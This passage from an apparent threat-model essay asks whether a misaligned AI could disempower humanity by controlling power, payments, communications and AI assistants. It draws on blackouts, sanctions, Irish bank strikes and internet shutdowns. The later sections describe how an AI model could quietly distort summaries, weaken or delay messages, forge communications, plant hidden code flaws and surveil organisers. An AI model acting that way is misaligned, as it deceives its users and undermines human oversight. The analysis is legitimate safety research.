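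The 90% figure comes from the novel *One Second After*, in which that share of the population is dead a year after such an attack. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett said he had read an early copy and asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether this was realistic. Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people. He reasoned that about 30 million, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy. High Frontier's *First Truths* (2016) reproduces the exchange.

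Later versions sound more official. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that the commission's 2008 report briefly discussed two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds of the population and 90%. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a commissioner, Wood, as estimating tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more". A range from 30 million deaths to 300 million suggests that the commission hadn't modelled the death toll in any detail.

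Graham's reasoning has some merit, because modern cities can't feed themselves and most people no longer have the animals, tools or skills of a nineteenth-century farm. But the United States has supported far more than 30 million people without widespread electricity. It had about 50 million in 1880, before it had any real grid, and 76 million in 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity. Graham also has to assume that for a year nobody restores any useful amount of power, runs tractors and lorries on the remaining fuel, or sends help from abroad.

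The first of these assumptions is the weakest. Bartlett thought an attack might destroy 100 to 200 large transformers, and concluded that the grid would be down for a year or more. Replacing that many could easily take longer than a year. But Ukraine has kept a rationed supply going with about half of its large substations damaged. American engineers would also repair and reconnect what they could, and run small separate grids around surviving power stations. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, expected a pulse to ruin far fewer transformers, though the commission's defenders disputed the institute's analysis in The Washington Times (2017). According to Militarist Monitor's *About the EMP Commission*, the commission's own reports were less pessimistic than the headline number and concluded that the country could prepare well enough to recover in good time.

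At Puerto Rico's death rate, the United States would lose about 300,000 people, roughly a thousandth of what the 90% claim implies. That estimate is too low for a national blackout, because Puerto Rico could receive supplies by ship from a mainland that still had power. A year with no power and no outside help could kill many millions. But the 90% figure is a guess that a chairman agreed with at a hearing, so it doesn't support the premise that control of a few chokepoints would be enough to disempower humanity.

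### How much the three cases can tell us

Every recovery described here had help from somewhere that still had power. France and Morocco helped restart Iberia's grid, the mainland supplied Puerto Rico, and the European Union has supported Ukraine. If every continent lost power, no such help would be available. Ukraine is the closest of these cases to an attack by a hostile AI, because Russia keeps attacking the grid as it is repaired, but Russia doesn't control Ukraine's banks, communications or borders. An AI that also controlled those could do more damage with fewer attacks. It would still need weapons or lasting access to many control systems, as well as power for its own computers.

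In a blackout, mobile phone masts fail within hours, tap water often within a day or two, and hospitals within several days unless they get more diesel. Households with solar panels and batteries, or villages with hand pumps, can last much longer, but most city dwellers have neither.

How long it takes to restore power depends mainly on what is broken. If the equipment is intact and crews can operate it by hand, restarting a dead grid (a "black start") takes between half a day and a few days. Restoring the lines across one wrecked island took most of a year, and replacing large transformers takes two to four years if the factories that make them are still running. But rationed power can return long before repairs are complete, and in Ukraine it has usually returned within days. Small generators and solar panels don't need the grid, so an AI would have to find and disable them one by one.

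People can run a government, an army and most of an economy on a few hours of electricity a day, as Ukrainians have shown. If they had none for a week or two, they could still meet, travel short distances and repair things, but hospitals and waterworks would be failing, and the authorities would have little time for anything but those emergencies. Nobody knows what a modern country could do after a year without electricity.

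## Payments: trading without the banking system

A blackout stops card terminals and cash machines, but payments can also fail when the power is on. In that case, farms, factories and lorries would still work, and people would lose only their usual way of paying one another. Something like this happened in Ireland in 1970, when the main banks closed for about half a year and most people carried on trading.

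### The layers of a payment

When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which checks the account and approves the purchase. The shop has only a promise of payment until settlement, when the banks add up what they owe one another and pay the difference, usually from accounts at the central bank. Payments between countries usually go through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks, and the instructions mostly travel over SWIFT.

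| Layer | Who runs it | What people can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | central banks issue it, and banks distribute it | notes already in circulation, foreign notes |
| Cards | mainly Visa and Mastercard outside China | cash, transfers, national card systems |
| Bank transfers | one or a few clearing systems per country | cash, cheques, cards |
| Messages between banks | mainly SWIFT for payments abroad | rival messaging services, email |
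| Settlement | central banks and large correspondent banks | credit, for a while |

Settlement is the most concentrated layer, since each currency has one central bank behind it. SWIFT is better known, but it carries only messages. A bank cut off from SWIFT can send its instructions another way if another bank is still willing to move the money.

Whoever controlled one of these layers could exclude a particular person or country, or stop payments for everybody. An excluded country's neighbours can still make payments, and some will act as go-betweens for a fee. If payments stop for everybody, there are no go-betweens, but everybody has a reason to accept a substitute.

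### Iran and Russia

SWIFT is based in Belgium and must obey European Union law. In March 2012 it disconnected about 30 Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. It readmitted most of them in 2016, after Iran's nuclear agreement, and suspended some again in November 2018, after the United States left the agreement and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over 1 million in 2013. The loss of SWIFT explains only part of this fall, because European countries also stopped buying the oil and the United States threatened other buyers.

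Iran's workarounds were expensive. India paid for some oil in rupees, which Iran could spend only on Indian goods, and Turkey sent Iran several billion dollars' worth of gold in 2012. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company, INSTEX, that would let traders cancel out debts without sending money to or from Iran. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Chinese refineries helped Iran much more. By 2024 it was again exporting about 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, nearly all to China and at a discount.

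Russia was better prepared when the EU barred seven of its banks from SWIFT in March 2022 and more of them later. After Visa and Mastercard cut off several Russian banks in 2014, Russia built its own system for processing domestic card payments. When both companies left in 2022, Russians' existing cards kept working in Russian shops, though not abroad. Russia also had its own messaging service for banks and could use China's. The EU at first let the bank that handled its payments for Russian gas stay on SWIFT.

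According to Russian customs figures, exports were worth about $490 billion in 2021, $590 billion in 2022, when energy was expensive, and $434 billion in 2024. Imports in 2024 were about $283 billion, slightly less than before the war. Much of this trade had moved into yuan and roubles. Trade with India left Russian exporters with billions of rupees that they struggled to spend. At the end of 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's war industry, and many Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused ordinary payments as well. Importers turned to intermediaries, who often charged several per cent. A few firms bartered, including one that arranged to swap chickpeas for Pakistani mandarins. In 2024 Russia legalised cryptocurrency for foreign trade.

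If every Russian importer had paid a 5% commission in 2024, the total would have been about $14 billion, well under 1% of GDP. Exclusion from SWIFT therefore made trade slower and more expensive without stopping it. But both countries still had their own central banks and currencies, and could still sell to China.

### Judges without bank cards

Individuals have none of these advantages. The United States has been imposing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave offenses, since February 2025. By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's 18 judges, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president*. One sanctioned judge, Kimberly Prost of Canada, lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

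Corlin (2026), in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare*, describes how the sanctions affect Nicolas Guillou, a French judge. He can't use most credit cards, because Visa and Mastercard dominate the market. When he booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American company, it cancelled the booking within hours. Some banks refuse any payment from a sanctioned person, which is more than the sanctions require. Guillou, who is 50, manages because he remembers living without the internet. He thinks the sanctions would be "a true civil death" for a 25-year-old.

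On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The measures cut it off from American financial services, technology companies and dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The broadest licence allowing existing dealings to continue expires on 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*.

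UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position* reports that the court has prepared by moving its finances away from the dollar and American banks, and now uses only a few banks that will process its payments without American involvement. Human rights groups want the court to have an account at the European Central Bank, which would be harder to intimidate than a commercial bank, according to Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*.

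In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to apply the EU's blocking statute before the licence expires. The statute can forbid European companies to comply with American sanctions. But when the EU extended it to the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies still left Iran because they had more to lose in the United States.

The judges' experience is more relevant to the chokepoint claim than Russia's, because people organising against an AI would mostly be individuals and small groups. An AI that ran the fraud checks at many banks could refuse their payments and let everyone else's through, so most customers would have no reason to complain. But the sanctioned judges are still judges, and they can spend cash or have friends buy things for them. Exclusion would make resistance slower and more tiring, but the exclusion itself would become harder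 to hide as it spread to more people.

### Ireland without its main banks

Stopping payments for everybody is a different problem. The best-known example is Ireland's bank strike of 1970, which *Money and Credit* (Krueger, 2018) describes. The banks that closed on 1 May held about 60% of deposits and had 640 branches. They reopened on 17 November and needed until February 1971 to process the cheques that had piled up. While the banks were closed, people kept writing cheques on their accounts there. A cheque normally turns into money within days, but during the strike anyone who accepted one was making a loan without knowing when the borrower would repay it.

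Murphy (1978), in *Money in an Economy without Banks*, argued that this network of debts let trade continue smoothly. Pubs and shops did much of the banks' work. Norman and Zimmerman (2016), in *The cheque republic*, describe a publican near Dublin who held cheques for thousands of pounds, accepted them only from his regulars and believed he had kept a few local factories going. Shops took in more notes than they needed and exchanged them for cheques from factories, which needed notes to pay wages.

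Trading without banks took a lot of work. A builder with ten employees told a reporter that he would have been hiring thirty without the strike. He spent Wednesday to Friday each week collecting cash for wages and could do nothing else. In a central bank survey, 60% of firms had moved staff onto this kind of work. Accounts differ on how the strike affected shops. Norman and Zimmerman take Murphy's figures to show no harm to retail sales in 1970, but Krueger reports that Murphy found significant falls in two months out of seven.

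In *Banks and the Economy*, Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026) are more sceptical that Ireland got by without banks. They study an earlier strike, in 1966, which closed 829 of the country's 836 commercial bank branches for three months. National output grew by 0.8% that year, although the finance ministry had forecast 3.8% and an independent institute 3.5%. Output fell in the quarter when the strike began and then recovered. Industries with large stocks of materials and finished goods tended to do better.

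Other strikes that year may explain some of the shortfall. A long British seamen's strike overlapped with the bank strike, but the seamen's strike was probably not the main cause, because Irish exports beat the forecasts. If the bank strike caused the whole shortfall, it cost Ireland about 3% of that year's output, which is much worse than the popular story suggests but far from collapse.

### How long people will accept promises

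Krueger thinks the arrangement of 1970 could not have lasted much longer. When the banks reopened, each trader would have to cover all the cheques he had written. He could do so if

(1 − f) · R + D + C + O ≥ W,

where R is the value of the cheques he has received, f the share of them that bounce, D his bank balance when the strike began, C his cash, O the overdraft he can expect, and W the value of the cheques he has written. R and W grow for as long as the strike lasts, but D and O stay the same.

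Suppose a shop receives £1,000 of cheques a month, writes £1,000 of its own, and has £300 in cash, savings and overdraft combined. If 5% of the cheques it receives are bad, it loses £50 a month and can cover its own cheques for six months. At 10% it can last only three. When a trader writes as much as he receives, this is another buffer time:

buffer time = (D + C + O) / (f × cheques received per month).

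A worried trader can write fewer cheques than he receives, but not everyone can do this at once, because every cheque written is one that someone else receives. If they all try, spending falls. Ireland may have been getting close to this point. About 60% of the retailers surveyed would have kept accepting cheques for only a limited time, or weren't sure how long they would have continued. Uncleared cheques reached a total of more than £3,000 million according to Norman and Zimmerman, and £5,000 million according to Krueger, who puts that at almost three times GDP.

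After the strike an unusual number of businesses failed, and the police were investigating 750 cases of fraud, about ten times the usual number. The banks prevented worse by lending freely to customers who had overspent. When the banks closed again in 1976, people were less trusting, and one publican put up a banner that read, "When the banks start serving booze, we will start cashing cheques".

Ireland had several advantages in 1970 besides publicans who knew their customers. People had seen the strike coming and withdrawn cash. Irish shops accepted British pounds at face value, and the amount in circulation rose from about £5 million to £40 million. Some smaller banks stayed open, and about 40% of the firms surveyed opened accounts at other institutions. Most important, people expected the banks to reopen and did not doubt that they were solvent or that their records were sound. If an AI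 had altered the records, nobody could have verified the balance behind a cheque.

### India without most of its cash

India had the opposite problem in 2016, when it lost most of its cash but still had its banks. On 8 November the government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86% of the cash in circulation, were no longer legal tender. The new notes took months to arrive.

*Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2018) compared districts where new notes arrived slowly with districts where they arrived faster, using employment surveys and satellite measurements of light at night to estimate economic activity. It found that the cash shortage left output and employment at least 2 percentage points lower in the last quarter of 2016 than they would otherwise have been, and that the effect faded over the next few months. The true loss was probably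 larger, because a comparison between districts misses any harm that affected all of them equally.

Ireland lost most of its banks and India lost most of its cash, and each loss did limited damage over a few months. But people in both countries relied on what was left. Irish shops still had notes to exchange for cheques, and Indians with bank accounts could use cards and transfers. Neither case is a good guide to losing cash and banks at once. A country that uses very little cash could come close to that if its banks stopped operating.

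### Paying offline

Sweden may be the nearest to that position, since Swedes use cash for only about one shop purchase in ten. In the euro area, cash still accounted for about half in 2024. Few people in either place could write a cheque today, and a supermarket cashier seldom knows whether a customer can be trusted to pay later. That doesn't rule out credit. In 1970 Dunnes, a large Irish chain, cashed cheques for people who were mostly strangers, and its staff had to judge each case. Firms also know their regular suppliers and customers, and often give customers a month or more to pay, so wholesale trade could run on credit more easily than shops could.

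Central banks have begun to plan for short outages. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as its target for letting people buy food, medicine and fuel by card when the connection is down. The terminal stores an offline card payment and sends it to the bank later, so someone has to bear the risk that the account is empty, as with an Irish cheque. The European Central Bank also wants a digital euro that can pass directly from one phone to another, but doesn't expect to issue it before 2029.

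These measures would help for days, and all except cash need a charged device. In a longer stoppage, governments would have to do more. Krueger writes that Ireland might have had to consider barter, a new system for clearing cheques, and payment orders issued by the government. A government could also guarantee shops against losses, or ration food without charging for it. All of these options are clumsy, but none requires a factory or a rare machine.

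### A weak chokepoint that makes others worse

Payments are concentrated enough to be a chokepoint, but people can start using substitutes on the first day. Payments matter mainly because people need them to get around other shortages. Germany replaced Russian gas by paying other suppliers, and Ukrainian towns bought generators. Without payments, both would have depended on sellers willing to wait for their money, including foreign sellers with little reason to trust them. Towards the end of the strike in Ireland, manufacturers found it increasingly hard to get credit from foreign suppliers. An AI that stopped both payments and communications would do more damage, because wholesalers who couldn't telephone a customer's other suppliers would find it harder to decide whether to trust that customer.

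An AI that still needed paid human workers would have more to gain from excluding its opponents than from stopping payments for everybody.

Households that follow the Dutch advice could manage for about three days on cash alone. Businesses might last a few weeks, although The Irish Times' *May 19th 1970* reported a growing shortage of cash for wages less than three weeks into the Irish strike. People who know each other can start giving credit within days, but India took months to distribute new banknotes, and an excluded country may need years to arrange reliable ways of paying abroad.

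Meanwhile people can produce and trade most of what they did before. Ireland and India lost a few per cent of output, and Irish firms spent a lot of time looking for cash. A cashless country would probably lose much more, particularly if nobody knew when the banks would reopen or whether their records were still correct. No country has yet been through a shutdown like that.

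## Communications: acting together when networks are cut

In a blackout or a bank closure, people with working telephones can call a supplier, a repair crew or a neighbouring country for help. Resisting a misaligned AI would take more coordination. Engineers would have to repair systems while the AI tried to stop them, and soldiers would have to defend the repairs. If copies of the AI were running in several countries, people would have to shut them all down at about the same time, because any copy they missed could restart the others. People with food, power and money but no way to agree on a plan might never remove the AI, so communications matter more to the sufficiency premise than any other input.

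### Knowing that others will act

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement at a public meeting creates common knowledge, but sending each person the same private letter doesn't, because no reader can be sure that the others received theirs. Common knowledge matters when acting alone is useless or dangerous.

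Suppose ten boat crews on the island all want to retake the harbour. They need at least six boats, and the intruder will sink a smaller fleet. If the crews meet in the village hall, each hears nine promises and all ten sail. Suppose instead that each crew gets a separate message naming the day, and that some messages go astray. A crew that receives one has to guess how many others did. If p is the chance that any other crew received it, and every crew that receives it sails, then the chance that at least five of the other nine turn up is

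P = Σ C(9, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9.

This comes to 99.9% if p is 90%, 90% if p is 70%, 50% if p is 50%, and 10% if p is 30%. If each crew will risk sailing only when the chance is at least 80%, they can sail when 70% of the messages get through. If the intruder stops half the messages, no boats sail, even though all ten crews are willing, because each crew can work out that the odds are too poor and that the others will reach the same conclusion.

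People can also learn something from a sudden loss of communications. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), an annual count of shutdowns for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, describes Tamu township in Myanmar, where the army cut internet and telephone lines in January 2025. An aid worker there said that people watch their phones and take shelter as soon as the connection drops, because they expect an airstrike. A cut that everybody notices at once can serve as the signal for a response agreed in advance. If the crews had agreed to sail on the first morning after the telephones failed, the intruder would prompt them to sail by cutting the lines.

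### Protests and killings during shutdowns

Egypt's 2011 shutdown is the best-known case of a shutdown failing to stop protests. After three days of protest, Hosni Mubarak's government turned off the internet and mobile phones across the country in the early hours of 28 January. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) compares that day with the first day of protest. Until the shutdown, the Cairo protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square. On the 28th they broke out all over the city. An earlier version of the study, reviewed by Slee (2011), counted eight separate protests in Cairo after the shutdown, up from a single gathering before it. By 6 p.m. on the 28th, the police had lost control and the army was replacing them. Mubarak fell two weeks later.

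As Keating explains in *How censorship can backfire*, one reason is that people had to leave home to find relatives or learn what was going on. Hassanpour also offers a model in which people join a protest when enough of their contacts have joined. Suppose a woman will go if at least half of her contacts are protesting. By phone she is in touch with ten people, two of whom are protesting, so she stays at home. When the phones fail, she is in touch with only three neighbours, and if the two protesters are among them, she joins. In the next street, where all the neighbours have stayed in, nobody goes, so the same cut can start a protest in one place and prevent one in another.

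Slee thought this possible but wasn't convinced. The shutdown also fell on a Friday, and organisers had already called for marches after midday prayers. Those marches would have started from mosques all over Cairo anyway.

*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) covers more cases, using daily records of protests and riots in African countries that disrupted their networks between January 2017 and early May 2019. It found that the disruptions had no strong, clear effect on protests in either direction. Protests that were already well under way generally continued as before or surged. Sudan blocked social media for 68 days from December 2018, and Facebook's share of social media use there fell from 56% to under 10%. People kept protesting, partly directed by an association of 17 unions, and the army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. But only about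 28% of Sudanese were online, so the movement could not have relied on Facebook alone.

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) studied the effects of shutdowns in India, where state governments had imposed about half of the world's known shutdowns. The shutdowns were much more strongly associated with increases in violent action than in peaceful protest. Rydzak infers that people turn to violence because it requires less communication and planning. Organised peaceful movements can still survive shutdowns. Indian farmers won the repeal of three farm laws despite them, according to *Digital Barricades and Blackouts* (Madapathi).

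These studies don't establish that shutdowns make protests grow. Governments tend to cut networks after intense demonstrations (Good Authority, *Why are so many African leaders shutting off the Internet in 2019*, 2019), so a protest that was already growing would look like a reaction to the cut.

Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet blackouts. She found significantly more killings around the blackouts, especially where government forces were fighting armed opponents. She also estimated how many killings had gone unrecorded, and found no sign that the government was using blackouts to hide them. In *Syria* (Myers West, 2015), an interview, Gohdes adds that the records run from March 2011 to September 2013 and that killings rose just before and during each blackout. When she shifted the blackout dates by up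 to 30 days in either direction, the effect disappeared, which makes coincidence less likely. Rebel groups used the internet to coordinate offensives and warn one another, so the army gained by attacking while they were offline. Gohdes doesn't argue that the blackouts themselves caused the deaths.

These findings are compatible because they concern different activities. A crowd can gather in a street without telephones, but rebel groups in different towns can't easily time a joint attack without them. The army's role also mattered. Egypt's police faced more crowds than they could handle and its army stayed practically neutral, whereas Syria's army was already fighting its opponents.

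Removing an AI would be more like the Syrian rebels' task than the Egyptian crowd's. A crowd could surround the data centre in its own town, but disconnecting twenty data centres in different countries on the same night would take planning, timing and secrecy. Cutting communications does the most damage to plans of that kind.

### The shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

Rosson and Anthonio count at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. The total includes national blackouts, local cuts and blocks on single platforms, and 125 took place during armed conflicts. Some shutdowns cover very small areas. According to Azim's *Cost of Access* (2026), India's home ministry suspended mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of a student protest in Delhi for a little over two days in July 2026.

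Nepal left the internet on but banned 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025, after they failed to register with the government. The ban set off mass protests, which soon turned against corruption as well. More than 75 people reportedly died. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. Protesters then debated who should lead an interim government in a group of more than 100,000 members on Discord, a chat service, which would have been very difficult to do by courier.

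Afghanistan's Taliban government went much further, cutting internet and mobile phone service nationwide for about two days from 29 September 2025. Airlines cancelled flights, banks stopped work, and United Nations staff fell back on radio and a few satellite links. Taliban officials used the same phone networks as everybody else, which probably helped keep the shutdown short.

Iran has kept people offline for much longer. It imposed blackouts on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, and on 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked. In March, connectivity was at 1% of its ordinary level (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Spent One-Third Of 2026 In Internet Blackout*, 2026). The government began to restore access on 26 May, after 87 days (Dovhaniuk, *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*). The monitoring group NetBlocks calls this the longest nationwide internet shutdown in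 modern history (cited in Finance.ua, *В Иране возобновилась работа интернета после трех месяцев блокировки*, 2026).

Iran could keep the blackout going partly because it had built a domestic network. The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026) reports that most of the country's 90 million people could reach only sites and services on that network, though a few "whitelisted" SIM cards still seemed able to open a handful of state-approved websites. The government was still in office when it restored the internet, which is evidence that a state can keep a large population off the global internet for months and survive, but doesn't show that the blackout saved the government. By 12 February there were 7,002 confirmed killings from the crackdown on the January protests, and fear of being shot probably kept more people at home than the lack of internet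 did.

### What still gets through

Smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave some Iranians a way round the blackout. Philenews' *Ιράν* (2026) reports that in January, jamming made these connections lose about 30% of their data at first, and up to 80% in some areas. The government wanted to make the service too unreliable to organise with, which was easier than blocking it entirely. Video calls can't survive such losses, but short texts can because the terminal resends the missing pieces.

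Estimates put the number of terminals in Iran in the tens of thousands. If 50,000 worked and 20 people shared each, a million people could get messages out, or about one Iranian in ninety. Analysts quoted by The National doubt that even large-scale smuggling could reconnect the country, because the terminals are illegal and need electricity and a clear view of the sky.

Satellite internet is also easier to cut off than it looks. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 such shutdowns in 2025, up from four in 2024. Most governments confiscated terminals or threatened their owners. Chad cut off two refugee camps for three days by suddenly demanding permit fees. An AI would have fewer officials to enforce such measures, but it might not need any if it controlled Starlink's systems. A software failure stopped Starlink's service worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025.

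People carried other messages by hand. An activist in Myanmar told Access Now that when someone falls ill and there is no internet, the village sends a person by motorbike to get help, sometimes too late. In Tanzania, people filmed security forces shooting civilians during a five-day blackout in October 2025, and activists got the recordings out in small batches.

People could use several other networks, and the table gives rough figures for each. Terrain, weather and equipment make a large difference.

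| Method | Typical reach | What it can carry | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers | as far as fuel and roads allow | whole libraries on a memory card | hours or days of delay |
| Phone-to-phone (mesh) apps | tens of metres per hop | short texts | needs many phones close together |
| Handheld radios | a few kilometres | one speaker at a time on each channel | anyone can listen |
| Shortwave radio | hundreds or thousands of kilometres | speech, or slow text | needs trained operators |
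| Broadcast radio | a region or a continent | one voice to millions | listeners can't reply |

Mesh apps pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, so they don't need mobile masts. They work much better in a packed square than across a string of villages. Protesters in several countries have downloaded them in large numbers, but downloads are a poor guide to how many messages arrived.

Broadcast radio is especially useful for creating common knowledge, because listeners know that their neighbours can hear the same announcement. With one working transmitter, organisers could tell everyone in a region who has a battery radio when and where to meet. But the transmitter would be an obvious target, and listeners couldn't confirm that they were coming.

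Shortwave radio can cross oceans by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, without cables or satellites. Its capacity is easy to estimate:

messages per day = (bits per second × 86,400 × share of time the link works) / bits per message.

A 100-word message takes about 4,800 bits. A link that carries 1,000 bits a second and works half the time can therefore send 9,000 such messages a day, which is plenty for a group of governments agreeing on a plan. But if a million people in one city each wanted to send one message a day, they would need about 110 of these links. Sending a one-megabyte photograph would occupy a link for more than four hours.

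### Streets and continents

There is good evidence that people without a network can act together in a street or town, and sometimes across a whole country. There is very little evidence about coordination between continents, because in every shutdown described here the rest of the world stayed online. For example, Cameroonians and Chadians abroad publicised the shutdowns at home, and foreign broadcasters could report on Egypt. If networks failed everywhere, nobody outside could pass messages on.

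Governments fought two world wars without the internet, so joint action across oceans doesn't require fast connections. But they had telegraph networks and large staffs of trained operators, most of which are gone. Amateur radio operators, who probably number a few million worldwide, could replace some of this capacity, but they would need to know which messages to carry and for whom.

The First World War also shows a danger in relying on fallback networks: an enemy may be able to intercept the messages sent over them. Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables at the start of the war. Germany then reached other continents by radio and through other countries' cables, where Britain could intercept its messages. In 1917 British codebreakers read a German message offering Mexico an alliance, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

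### When the network stays on

Iran's government could cut off the public because it kept connections for itself. An AI might have no separate network, and its copies would probably communicate over the same cables as everybody else, which is why some people have proposed shutting down the internet as a defence against it. It would then have good reason to leave the network running and to watch, filter or forge what people send.

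In the interview with Myers West, Gohdes describes a separate study of regional internet access in Syria. Where the government provided access, it had singled out a higher proportion of the people it killed, for example by arresting or torturing them, perhaps partly because it was spying on users. Where it restricted access, its violence was more indiscriminate, as Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence* also reports. An AI trying to find the few people organising against it might gain more by monitoring a working network than by cutting it.

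Filtering could be hard to notice. If an engineer's invitation to a meeting arrives a day late, she will probably blame an overloaded server. Internet Society (2026) reports that it is increasingly hard to tell whether outages large enough to show up in national traffic are deliberate. An AI that delayed a few hundred messages a day would leave much less evidence.

Forgery has already worked on a small scale. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with faked colleagues. But a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender failed almost at once in March 2022. It was crude, Ukrainian officials had warned people to expect something like it, and Zelensky quickly published a denial. A better forgery would be more dangerous if the AI could also block the denial.

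People could therefore stop trusting messages before the network fails. Suppose all the boat crews' messages arrive, but each crew thinks there is an even chance that any promise it hears was forged in the name of a crew that won't come. The odds are the same as when half the messages were lost, so the fleet stays in port. A few exposed forgeries might create that much suspicion, so the AI wouldn't have to forge half the messages.

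So far, though, trust in messages has been fairly robust. Decades of email fraud haven't stopped people using email, because most messages are genuine and people can check the important ones another way. An AI that forged messages on a large scale would also reveal that people had an enemy, which, according to MIRI's essay, is the hardest thing for them to agree on. They could then make important decisions in person.

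Digital signatures would also help. They let a recipient check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it, even if it crossed a hostile network or came by shortwave. Both sides must have exchanged keys safely beforehand, and their devices must be free of the AI's control. A signature can't get a blocked message through, and it is little help to someone who reads only an AI assistant's summary of the message.

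### How long people could manage

Calls stop as soon as the network does, although in a blackout the batteries in mobile masts usually keep it running for a few hours, which gives people time to make arrangements. After that, people have only the plans they have already made, which become less useful as circumstances change.

The farther apart people are, the longer they need to work around a network cut. Neighbours can reach each other in minutes, and a town could probably organise meetings and couriers within a day. Governments, armies and power companies might set up a basic radio network between countries in a few days if they had operators, equipment and codes ready, and in weeks or months if they didn't. Restoring ordinary service to whole populations could take years if the AI had destroyed the equipment. If the network were full of forged messages, people could exchange new cryptographic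 keys in person within weeks, but they would first have to realise that they needed to.

While networks are cut, people can still run a town, repair what they have parts for and gather crowds too large for the police to control. They would struggle to order parts from abroad. To shut down data centres in many countries at once, they would depend on a few slow radio links that the AI could probably overhear and might be able to jam.

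## AI assistants and agent platforms as intermediaries

Telephone lines, masts and satellites are channels that carry what people say, whereas an AI assistant is an intermediary that searches, summarises and recommends for people, and increasingly writes, buys and books for them too. Whoever controls an intermediary can steer what people do together without cutting off their communications. For example, an engineer whose assistant summarises her messages may never learn of a meeting if the summary omits the invitation, even though the network delivered it.

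The island's boat crews show how little steering this might take. Each crew sails only if it sees at least an 80% chance of having enough boats, which it does when it thinks each of the others is 70% likely to come. Suppose an assistant now relays the crews' messages. It doesn't block or forge any, but it makes every promise sound slightly weaker, so that "we'll be there unless the engine fails" becomes "they hope to come". If that lowers each crew's estimate from 70% to 60%, the chance of having enough boats falls to 73% and nobody sails.

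### Who runs the assistants

In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Google soon afterwards reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. These counts are about a year old and not directly comparable, but they leave little doubt that two companies handle a large part of the world's use of assistants.

The market for programming tools is a little less concentrated. Fortune (2026) lists the main ones as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, and Cursor, which SpaceX bought in 2026. GitHub Copilot runs mostly on models from other companies on the list, so there are fewer independent suppliers than products.

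Businesses have been slower to adopt agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter of them used agents at least moderately, so the share among all companies must be lower. Only one in five of the surveyed companies had a mature way of governing agents.

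Agents communicate with other services through protocols, which are agreed formats for requests and replies. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects a model to files and tools, Google's Agent2Agent lets agents message one another, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an assistant buy things from a shop. All three are public, so anyone can build a service that uses them. The protocols are therefore poor chokepoints, but the companies that run the assistants can still interfere with the requests and replies that pass through them, and in principle their models could too.

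| What the assistant does | What its provider could do | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and summarises | exclude a website for everyone | leave out one finding |
| Writes and sends messages | close a user's account | weaken a promise, or send it late |
| Buys and books | drop a shop or an airline | report that a cheap flight has sold out |
| Writes software | withdraw the model | add a hidden flaw |

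Most interference by the provider would affect many users in the same way, so people would soon notice it. But a single user would struggle to tell most interference by the model from an ordinary mistake.

### How far assistants can move people

Researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and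 the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

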